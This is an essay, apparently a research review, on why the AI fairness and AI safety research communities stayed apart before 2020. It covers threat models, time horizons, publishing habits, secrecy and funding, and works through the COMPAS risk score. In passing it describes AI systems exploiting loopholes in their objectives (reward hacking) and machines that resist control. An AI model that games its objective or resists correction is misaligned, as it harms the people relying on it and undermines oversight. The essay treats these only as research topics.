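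Steinhardt tentatively supported extra precautions, depending on the scale of the possible harm. An AI system that "harms a few people" would create a legal liability but perhaps should not prompt a major effort. A system that could do damage on a global scale would justify substantial precautions. He then listed five risks that might reach that scale, not including discrimination: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, machines that pursue too narrow a goal, mass unemployment, and systems too opaque for people to understand or control.

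Discrimination is missing from this list because of the size of the harm, not its timing. Steinhardt did not think AI would soon outperform humans at everything, but he expected many of his five risks to arrive before it did, and automation was already reducing the number of jobs. Unemployment was also on AI Now's agenda. His threat model therefore separated him from fairness research more than his time horizon did.

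A fairness researcher could have challenged Steinhardt's threshold, which was material harm to a large fraction of the world's population. A biased score harms one defendant at a time, but when courts all over a country use it, the victims are no longer "a few people". Adding up the harm from similar software in lending, hiring and policing might even bring the total near the threshold, a possibility Steinhardt did not consider when he set it. The dispute would have been about how to count harms, which the two communities could usefully have discussed.

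The next year Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with researchers from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. They limited themselves to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. In the introduction they said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, but set these topics aside as a different class of problem. Near the end they listed fairness again among related topics, with the question "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" and six references. They expected "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own.

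By June 2016, at least some leading safety researchers knew of the fairness literature and thought it urgent, so unawareness cannot explain why they stayed separate from it. The evidence that they seriously engaged with it is weaker, because Amodei and colleagues gave it one line in a list of neighbouring subjects and did not build on any of the six works.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also described a fairness problem without labelling it as one. Its section on *distributional shift* discussed systems that encounter data unlike their training data. It suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech, where existing systems did badly and were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. Those mistakes would affect people with accents. Two years later, Buolamwini and Gebru found a comparable weakness in software that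 classified faces.

Amodei and colleagues hoped for a system that could detect when its predictions were uncertain, while Buolamwini and Gebru reported errors separately for each group of people. Each method would have been useful in the other team's work. A face classifier with this ability might give no answer when it was uncertain, and reporting accuracy by accent would show a speech engineer which accents had too little data.

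Amodei and colleagues worried more about systems that directly control something, such as an industrial process, than about systems that only advise people. They wrote that advisory systems, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". But many of the systems that fairness researchers worried about most were advisory, such as those that produce a score for a judge or loan officer to act on. The fairness community focused on harm done by institutions using software, while the safety community focused on harm done by the machine itself, which became more dangerous the more it could do without people. Researchers with these different threat models would rank the same systems by danger in nearly opposite orders.

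The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide this difference. *Concrete Problems* describes its five problems as "ready for experimentation today". But in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the same work, Olah presented them as forward-looking, long-term research questions. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the problems existed in current systems and the researchers expected them to matter more as systems became more capable.

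### Who was arguing about the long term?

The sharpest disputes over time horizon in these years were not mainly between the fairness and safety communities. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) divided AI experts into "futurists", who favored attention to radically transformative AI, and "presentists", who favored attention to existing and near-term AI. Seth Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so he was closer to the futurists, but he wrote the paper to reconcile the two factions.

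Some futurists simply wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. Others held the longtermist ethical view that future people matter as much as people alive today. They cared about AI only because it might shape the long-term future, so they weighed its importance against that of nuclear war and global warming, and considered most near-term AI issues trivial by comparison.

He applied this reasoning to racial bias in the scoring of criminal defendants, citing the ProPublica investigation. He wrote that such bias might have little effect on the long-term future, at least compared with transformative AI. He found it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias could also lead them to ignore it in favour of long-term issues. This passage strongly supports the premise that the harms differed in kind, because a safety researcher who accepted the argument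 would have passed over the bias in COMPAS without denying that it was real or wrong.

Baum's presentists, however, were mostly ordinary AI researchers with no special interest in fairness. They avoided the far future because it was speculative and untestable, and some feared losing respectability. Many thought the social effects of their work were somebody else's job. One of his examples is Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

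Fairness researchers shared a time horizon with nearly the whole field of AI, yet Hardt remembers that most of that field found their subject silly. This weakens the case for time horizon as the main cause of the separation. Since a shared horizon did not bring fairness researchers much interest from most of their colleagues, a different horizon may not be why safety researchers lacked interest in their work.

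There is better evidence that time horizon affected who could talk about what at meetings. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Baum, Ariel Conn (2016), who worked for the Future of Life Institute, recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI. She said speakers often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Her job may have made her quick to notice such remarks, but she reported them within weeks. Some speakers also argued for keeping the subjects apart on the grounds that distant risks distracted from present harms.

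The safety side's meetings were less restrictive. The one in Puerto Rico, for example, had included sessions on economics and law. But those sessions did not bring in the organisers of the Montreal workshop, which suggests that something besides the time horizon was keeping the groups apart.

Baum draws a useful parallel with nanotechnology, where a mainstream majority wanted attention and money to go to near-term work rather than research on transformative possibilities. Differences in time horizon can evidently divide a technical field even when it has no equivalent of COMPAS. But that split resembles the one between safety researchers and mainstream AI, so it helps less to explain why safety researchers had so little to do with another small group that also worried about AI's effects on society.

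Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. In their view, people concerned with the long term should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could shape what happens later, and people concerned with the short term could use the others' forecasts and contingency plans. Baum added that regulating present-day AI would give officials and lawyers experience they would need for more advanced systems.

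Researchers may want to meet because they need to persuade the same regulators, even if they could never write a paper together. The premise that people seek out another field mainly for its methods and results is therefore too narrow for communities that both wanted to change how society handled AI. Most of their members may still have believed they had no reason to meet, which would have kept them apart as effectively as having no reason.

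### Beliefs about the speed of AI progress

A rival explanation is that the communities separated because they disagreed about how fast AI was progressing. Preparing for powerful machines is urgent if they are coming soon, but if progress is slow, there is time to deal with today's problems first. Two people with identical values could therefore end up in different communities. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that much of the disagreement about advanced AI seemed to depend on whether large advances were possible any time soon.

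In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not assume that superintelligence is imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone used the exchange to show how the two camps could misread each other. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

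Many people in the safety community expected transformative AI to be a long way off. Steinhardt did not think it would come soon, and Baum's ethical futurists considered it worth attention even if it was centuries away, as long as its probability was not zero. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that estimates still tended to run to decades in 2020 and even 2021. He cites an influential 2020 analysis whose median estimate was about three decades away. Häggström sympathises with the safety side and was writing after the quarrels of 2023, but the estimates he describes are published and can be checked.

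People could therefore join the safety community without expecting advanced AI soon. Doubt that it was possible at all may have done more to keep people out. Someone who was sure it was impossible had an obvious reason to ignore research on controlling it, while someone who expected it in thirty years might or might not take an interest, depending on their values. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that a person who thinks we should help the worst-off first would probably work on social justice whatever they believed about certain or extreme risks.

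Whether people thought anybody could do useful work yet may have mattered more than when they expected superhuman machines to arrive. Ng ended his complaint about Mars by asking, "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" Steinhardt considered this kind of objection reasonable in the abstract, and answered it with a list of research projects that people could start immediately. MIRI's mathematics would not have impressed someone who doubted that there was anything to study, even if they expected superhuman machines within their lifetime.

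None of this shows what fairness researchers themselves expected. Baum described the two factions from reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, and the best-known sceptics, Ng and Etzioni, did not belong to the fairness community.

Later events offer a rough test of whether beliefs about the speed of AI progress were the main obstacle between the communities. According to Häggström, timeline estimates have shortened since 2020, often to less than ten years. If beliefs about speed were the main obstacle, the shorter estimates should have brought the communities together, at least if both accepted them. Instead, they quarreled publicly in 2023. But AI ethics researchers may never have accepted the shorter estimates. In that case, the disagreement about speed would have grown, and the quarrel would be consistent with speed being the main obstacle.

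### One risk score, described three ways

COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated, helps illustrate how far the two communities' methods could transfer. Fairness researchers used it as their standard example, but a safety researcher could have described it too.

**As a problem of unequal errors.** ProPublica compared how often the score wrongly marked black and white defendants as dangerous. Northpointe replied that a high score meant roughly the same thing for both races, because similar shares of the high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both could be right. Suppose that the score either flags a defendant as high-risk or does not. Four quantities then describe how it performs in a group:

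- *p*, the **base rate**, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do *not* reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

Simple algebra ties them together:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

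Correct flags make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1−p gives the wrong flags as a share of the people who do not reoffend.

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
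|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and the score flags them | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend, but the score flags them | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged. More careful programming can't remove this conflict, because when base rates differ, an imperfect score that flags some reoffenders cannot equalise the PPV, the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping the PPV at 0.7 would require raising its FNR to 70%, so the score would miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. A court or a legislature has to decide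 which inequality to accept.

This description leaves out whether the score predicts the right thing. The algebra works equally well whatever "reoffend" stands for.

Courts and developers cannot observe every crime, so they use a new arrest or charge as a proxy objective. Suppose 60% of people in each group commit another crime. Police watch group A closely and arrest five in six of its offenders, but they arrest only half of those in group B. The records will then show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the table, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

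In the terms of *Concrete Problems*, the designers have specified the wrong objective, a mistake that Amodei and colleagues say causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A perfect predictor of arrests would still rate group A as more dangerous. Improving the predictor without improving its objective would only make it better at reproducing the habits of the police. Bostrom worried about the same fault in much more powerful systems.

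Treating the problem as a wrong objective leaves out who bears the errors. Even if the court could measure crime perfectly, the real base rates might differ between groups, and the three measures of fairness would conflict again. A safety researcher who had corrected the objective might consider the problem solved, even though people in one group still received more false alarms than people in the other.

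A court's use of a risk score can be described as an exercise of institutional power. The court relies on a score from a private company that keeps its formula secret. The defendant cannot examine the calculation and has no say in whether the court uses it. The score may also let a judge present a choice about someone's liberty as a technical finding. On this description, even a perfectly accurate score with equal error rates could be objectionable, because a government might use it to detain people for crimes they have not yet committed. Possible remedies include a right to challenge the score or a ban on its use.

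A critic who looks only at power can overlook the alternative to the score. If a court abandons the score, the judge still has to guess who is dangerous, and that guess may be less accurate, more biased and harder to audit. Choosing between the score and the judge's guess requires the error rates given in the other descriptions.

The three descriptions do not correspond exactly to the two communities, because fairness researchers also studied faulty proxies. In 2019 Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford wrote about how civil rights violations by the police distort the data behind predictive policing. They came to the problem of the wrong objective through law and policing rather than through a hypothetical robot.

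Other safety research, such as MIRI's work on corrigibility, would not have helped with COMPAS, because the software that produces the score has no way to predict that a court might stop using it or to prevent this. The premise that methods did not transfer is therefore true for research on machines that resist control, but largely false for research on how to specify a machine's goals.

### Rare bridges

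Before 2020, at least one researcher, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, drew an explicit technical connection between the fairness results and value alignment, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Chouldechova had shown that no imperfect score can satisfy several reasonable standards of fairness at once when base rates differ between groups. In work on whole populations, philosophers had similarly proved that no ranking of possible futures can satisfy all of a set of conditions that most people find compelling.

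Eckersley concluded that if any fixed objective must violate some standard people care about, a system that makes high-stakes decisions should not pursue one with complete confidence. It could instead remain uncertain about which objective is right, or leave some options unranked. The argument applies to a program that advises hospitals as well as to a superintelligence.

Such work refutes the strong version of the idea that different subjects kept the communities apart, in which methods could not transfer between them. It fits a weaker version, in which connecting the subjects was possible but took unusual effort or produced useful results too rarely for most people to try. But the rarity of such work fits every other explanation equally well. If the communities had stayed apart because of their funders or friends, few people would have connected the subjects either.

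Better evidence would come from people who looked for connections between the two fields and failed to find any, but most writers who looked reported finding some. Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful overlap, Baum proposed shared work, as did Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and Eckersley produced some. These publications probably overstate how easy connections were to find, since someone who found none would have had little to publish.

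Most of these attempts to connect the two fields also came from people who already took the long-term risks seriously. They could justify an interest in fairness as a way to influence later developments, whereas a fairness researcher who thought superhuman machines were fantasy had no similar reason to take an interest in long-term safety. The difference in subject matter was the same for both sides, so it cannot by itself explain why one side reached out more often.

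## Different disciplines and publication norms

Safety researchers who looked for links to fairness work usually found some but seldom pursued them. The obstacle may have been differences in the two communities' working practices rather than in their subject matter.

On this explanation, the separation begins during researchers' degrees, when they learn what counts as evidence. The evidence they produce limits where they can publish, and where they publish largely determines who reads, cites and hires them. They then pass the same standards on to the people they teach and hire.

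Two hypothetical researchers both worry about software that pursues the wrong objective. One trained in law and studies bail decisions. She collects statutes, court records and interviews, and submits her paper to a law review or a fairness conference. Lawyers, regulators and social scientists read it, and a law school hires her. The other trained in mathematics and studies machines that nobody has built, so he has no records to collect. He writes a proof that rests on assumptions about such a machine. A machine learning conference rejects it because the reviewer expects experiments, so the mathematician posts it online. Its readers already care about the subject, and some of them run an institute that hires him. The two researchers will probably never come across each other's work, even though neither dislikes or avoids the other.

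In the fairness community, people with different training met and built on each other's work. If this explanation is right, they should have stayed apart even when they worked on the same problem. Reporters at ProPublica found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors, and Chouldechova, a statistician, then explained it with algebra. O'Neil met lawyers, computer scientists and policy people in one room in Montreal. Hardt, a computer scientist, had more training in common with Steinhardt than with the lawyers at his own workshop. Different training alone was evidently not enough to keep people apart, so the explanation depends heavily on its later steps, about where people published and who read their work.

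### Where each community published

Before FAT* began in 2018, fairness researchers published wherever suited the result. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, appeared in the *California Law Review* and examined whether American employment discrimination law could deal with data-driven hiring. Computer scientists wrote for technical conferences, journalists investigated particular products, and AI Now issued its own annual reports.

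Safety researchers relied more on preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, and on reports from their own institutes. They also had LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and from 2018 the more technical Alignment Forum. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers, of which only 383 came from the earlier review of mostly peer-reviewed work. They left out blog posts because these usually lack standard bibliographic details. Some of the other 1,397 papers also passed peer review, and the collection runs to 2025, so these counts are only a rough guide to the years before 2020.

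Some safety researchers did publish at the main machine learning conferences. At NIPS in 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented *Inverse Reward Design*, in which a machine uses the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted. If the machine encounters lava that was absent from its training, it assigns equal probability to its designers wanting it to avoid, seek or ignore the lava, and so it keeps away. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a conference report by the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, describes this and several other safety papers that went through the same peer review as the other conference papers.

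| Outlet | Who checks the work first | Fairness example | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference proceedings | Other researchers | *Gender Shades* | *Inverse Reward Design* |
| Law reviews | Usually student editors | *Big Data's Disparate Impact* | Rare |
| Journalism | Editors | *Machine Bias* | Rare |
| Institute reports and preprints | Colleagues, if anyone | AI Now's annual reports | MIRI's agenda, *Concrete Problems* |
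| Web forums | Nobody, though readers comment and vote | Rare | LessWrong |

Fairness researchers used outlets with a large readership outside their community, while much safety work appeared where mainly the safety community would see it. Peer review separates the two communities less clearly, because some fairness work also appeared without it. No academic referee approved *Machine Bias*, and student editors choose most of what American law reviews print.

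On a forum, an author can post an idea the day it occurs to them and get comments from specialists by the evening. But outsiders have trouble finding forum posts and even more trouble judging them. *Against EA-Community-Received-Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that decision-makers cannot evaluate every technical claim themselves. Governments rely on peer review for this wherever they can, and the post doubted that comments and upvotes were a good replacement. A fairness researcher writing for a journal would have had the same difficulty, since citing a popular LessWrong post would hardly have impressed a referee. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly complains that safety researchers today have left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths too.

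### The epistemic culture of AI safety

The fullest academic study of these habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024), published in the online journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group decides what it knows. The study examines how the safety community sustains itself "through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". It covers four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

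They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career based on what she reads there. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers that other members have posted. Her reading, friends and career advice all come from this community. This fits the last step of the explanation, since nothing in such a career requires her to read the proceedings of FAT*.

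The study is much weaker evidence about 2014. Its lead author, Shazeda Ahmed, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that the work started in 2022. To find out who did AI safety, she and her colleagues first looked at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They therefore entered the community through a fund that did not exist before 2020, at a time when the field was receiving a lot of new money. The forums existed in 2014, but the study does not establish whether they already shaped people's careers to this degree.

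Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they could not compare the two communities. Most academic fields have their own meetings, job networks and prizes, and a similar study of the fairness community might find a similar loop involving law schools and FAT*. Ahmed is not a neutral observer because she has held a position at the AI Now Institute, but that hardly affects her description of how the forums work.

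On Overthink, Ahmed said that members of the safety community had usually studied computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics. The first four are also common among fairness researchers. She added that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had been "brushing shoulders with these people for years", but that they had always been at the edges of academic conversations. She was speaking in 2024 and did not date these encounters. If her recollection is accurate, the two groups could meet in person without engaging with each other's work.

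Some critics on the ethics side also felt shut out of computer science. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the *First Monday* issue that carried Ahmed's study thought a small group of rich industrialists constrained what mainstream computer science publications could print. By 2024 at least, safety researchers were therefore not the only ones publishing outside the mainstream.

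### Did secrecy come early enough?

A stronger version of the explanation is that safety researchers withheld their work, so outsiders could not have read it. Two well-known decisions seem to support this, but both came late.

MIRI began by publishing openly. A notice on the EA Forum, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, described Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's agenda as mainly for a technical audience, including AI scientists. MIRI stopped doing this by default on 22 November 2018, when Soares explained in its *2018 Update* that new research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them. By then the two communities had been separate for four years.

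Four days later, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the new policy but also listed several new posts that anyone could read, including "A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT". Causal decision theory (CDT) advises an agent to judge an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory (EDT) advises judging it by what it would be evidence for. A fairness researcher could have read that post for free and still learned nothing useful from it. Specialised language probably kept out far more readers than secrecy did, and it did so from the beginning.

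OpenAI made the other decision in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text it was given in fluent prose. The company published a paper about it but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. The decision to withhold the model came even later than MIRI's policy, and it concerned a model rather than research findings. It also gave the two communities something to discuss, since disinformation is a harm people do to each other with present-day software.

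Secrecy does not explain the separation either. MIRI hid its internal results from nearly all machine learning researchers and from most of the safety community, so this policy could not have separated safety from fairness in particular. The only early secrecy on record is the ban on quoting speakers at the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, and the Future of Life Institute still published the meeting's programme.

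### Where the norms were shared

The explanation also implies that the two communities should have had more contact where they used the same outlets. They shared the big machine learning conferences throughout the period. FAT/ML started at NIPS and met in 2015 at ICML, the other leading conference in the field. Safety researchers also ran workshops at NIPS, at first under the name "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In December 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues took a more explicitly long-term approach in the workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Their announcement compared machines that exploit loopholes in their goals with people who have badly designed incentives.

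Krakovna, who worked at DeepMind and with the Future of Life Institute, wrote reports on these conferences soon after they ended. Her reports are among the best evidence of what a safety researcher noticed there. After NIPS 2016, Krakovna (2016) was pleased by the amount of safety content and counted a symposium on machine learning and the law as "near-term AI safety". She was evidently willing to treat subjects that fairness researchers cared about as part of her own field.

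The keynotes at NIPS 2017 were an even better opportunity, because they presented the concerns of both communities from the main stage in the same week. Kate Crawford of AI Now spoke about bias to a conference of nearly 8,000 researchers. According to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*, she used no equations and urged the audience to look for ways to reduce the accidental or deliberate harm their creations might do. Another keynote speaker, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, ended his talk by asking how to make sure that machines that might become smarter than people would share human values.

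Krakovna wrote in her 2017 report that she had "particularly enjoyed" Crawford's keynote on neglected problems in AI fairness. This is good evidence against the idea that leading safety researchers ignored or despised the subject. But she gave the keynote only part of one sentence, then summarised four papers on goals, human feedback and machines that can be interrupted, followed by two talks from the Aligned AI workshop and her own work on interpretability (making a system's reasoning visible to people). She didn't connect any of this to Crawford's talk.

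One of the two workshop talks does not fit well with an explanation based on disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compared giving a machine an objective with writing a contract. Nobody can draft a contract that covers every contingency, and the parties have an incentive to exploit whatever it leaves out. A machine's objective has the same gaps, which lead to side effects and loophole-seeking. Krakovna called this "a really interesting research direction". Safety researchers could therefore learn from a legal scholar when she addressed their problem, yet they paid little attention to the many fairness researchers who had trained in machine learning. In both cases, shared subject matter seems to have mattered more than shared training.

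The communities also met outside the machine learning conferences. In January 2017, eleven months before her keynote, Crawford sat on a panel with the law professor Ryan Calo at the beneficial AI conference in Asilomar, a leading safety meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's programme, their session was about making law and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient", and an earlier panel that morning included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. The organisers had invited one of the best-known people on the fairness side, but they put her in a separate session on the last day, while Amodei, Soares and Krakovna discussed the technical research agenda on another panel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably call this compartmentalized coexistence.

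In 2019 Krakovna helped to organise a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and one of its main goals was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together. The organisers grouped problems by technical type instead of by time horizon. They placed fairness with reward hacking and side effects under *specification*, which means defining what a system is for. The other two headings were *robustness*, or coping with unexpected conditions, and *assurance*, or monitoring and controlling a system while it runs.

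About 100 people came. As Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, recorded, the 35 accepted papers divided as follows:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

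Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system fail. The imbalance was therefore in the submissions and did not come from the organisers rejecting fairness papers. Few fairness researchers seem to have submitted papers. They had their own conference by then, and may not have read "Safe ML" as an invitation.

The workshop brought near-term and long-term researchers together, but the near-term ones were mostly interested in attacks and robustness. They ran the same kinds of experiment as the safety researchers, and their work was relevant to a specific safety problem. As the panellists pointed out, a machine exploiting a loophole can be seen as finding an adversarial example for its own goal. This supports the idea that shared methods help people to mix. But Hardt and other fairness researchers also had the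 training to write for such a workshop, and it attracted hardly any of them.

The panellists gave two reasons why near-term and long-term work were difficult to combine. The first concerned subject matter. Near-term problems often resemble long-term ones, but their solutions may not be general enough to transfer. The second concerned disciplines, as the panellists wanted social scientists to contribute more to mathematical definitions of fairness. Abel (2017), an ordinary attendee who had taken notes on Crawford's keynote, thought in *NIPS 2017* that safety research was beginning to mix with the rest of machine learning, despite differences in "motivations, methods, and even language". But he was describing contact with machine learning in general, not with the fairness community.

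The conference most open to both communities was AIES, on AI, ethics and society, which began in 2018. Its 2019 proceedings contain Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a written version of the argument about contracts. They also contain *Actionable Auditing*, in which Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested whether the companies named in *Gender Shades* had improved their products. Because reviewers for one conference accepted both kinds of work, it is hard to argue that the two communities' standards of evidence were incompatible, though this doesn't show that either pair read the other's paper.

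When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later measured the similarity between ethics and safety research, they counted all 833 AIES papers as ethics papers, which would include Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper on alignment. Some of the similarity they found may therefore come from safety papers counted as ethics papers.

### Who read whom

Most signs of interest at these meetings came from the safety side, as did most attempts to connect the two subjects. Fairness researchers who reported enjoying a talk on value alignment before 2020 are harder to find. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* had three themes, which were research with a focus on bias, policy under the new Trump administration, and law with a focus on basic rights. None of them was the control of advanced AI, though experts from several disciplines took part. A list of themes can't show what people discussed informally, but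 Asilomar put the other community's concerns on its programme and AI Now apparently did not.

Safety researchers' interest may also have been shallower than it looks. From 2018 many of them kept up with their field through the *Alignment Newsletter*, in which Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarised new research. Krakovna noted that the newsletter had covered two of the five long-term papers from her ICLR workshop. One was Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a private market in AI regulation under government supervision, and the other was an algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes by asking an adviser. She mentioned no summary of either fairness paper, but she described only the long-term papers individually. Counting the fairness papers in the newsletter's early issues would be a simple measure of how much of that literature reached safety researchers.

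Even if both communities were equally curious, differences in publishing could explain some of the imbalance. Fairness findings appeared in the news and in a keynote that everyone at NIPS could attend. Fairness researchers would have heard of *Superintelligence* and Musk's warnings through the news too, but not of corrigibility or inverse reward design. To learn about those, they would have had to pick the right workshop out of dozens or visit a forum where they knew nobody, and the version of the argument they had heard in the news gave them little reason to make the effort.

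## Different funders

The two communities also drew on different money. Rich donors who feared superhuman machines paid for much of the safety research, while foundations concerned with civil rights, universities and technology companies paid for much of the fairness research. People who blame money for the separation could mean any of three claims:

- Money created the separation. Without donors who had different aims, the same people would have worked on both subjects, or at least met.
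- Money kept the communities apart once they existed, because each side's funders paid for its own jobs, meetings and institutions.
- Money followed interests that researchers already had. Each group found donors who agreed with it, and the two would have stayed apart on any budget.

If only the last claim is true, money was not a cause of the separation. Large grants from before December 2014 would support the claim that money created it. If money kept the separation in place, people who shared a funder should have mixed more than people who did not.

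### Who paid for what

Safety research first received a large sum in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. That July, the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

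The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, gave $1,186,000 of the $7 million. It did so because promising proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy then became the main funder of safety research. In August 2016 it committed $5,555,550 over five years to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money, according to Open Philanthropy (2016).

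A much larger grant followed in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI. That year it also gave $1,995,425 to the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017), and $3.75 million over three years to MIRI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). Open Philanthropy made the largest grant of the period in January 2019, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). The Hewlett Foundation added $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity that November (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown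 University*, 2019).

The biggest philanthropic commitment on the fairness side was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which began in January 2017 with $27 million. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and Hewlett and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). In July the fund awarded its first $7.6 million, of which two university centres at Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million, among them AI Now, FAT/ML and Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation (Omidyar Network, 2017).

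Other foundations gave smaller sums. The Ford Foundation gave AI Now $250,000 to hire someone to guide research on civil rights (Ford Foundation, 2017) and another $250,000 for policy research (Ford Foundation, 2019). Luminate, another of the Omidyar organisations, lists a grant to AI Now of $1.5 million over 44 months in *The AI Now Institute*. The MacArthur Foundation gave Data & Society $600,000 over two years, and $41,000 to study wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York. The Sloan Foundation's *New York University* (2019) lists almost $2 million for the university to study the data that developers use to train and test AI.

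| Date | Side | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Safety | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| August 2015 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.6 million over 5 years |
| January 2017 | Fairness | Hoffman, Omidyar Network and others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million |
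| March 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over 3 years |
| March 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute | $2 million |
| October 2017 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over 3 years |
| October 2017 | Fairness | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $0.25 million |
| 2017 | Fairness | Luminate | AI Now | $1.5 million over 44 months |
| 2018 | Fairness | MacArthur Foundation | Data & Society | $0.6 million over 2 years |
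| January 2019 | Safety | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million over 5 years |
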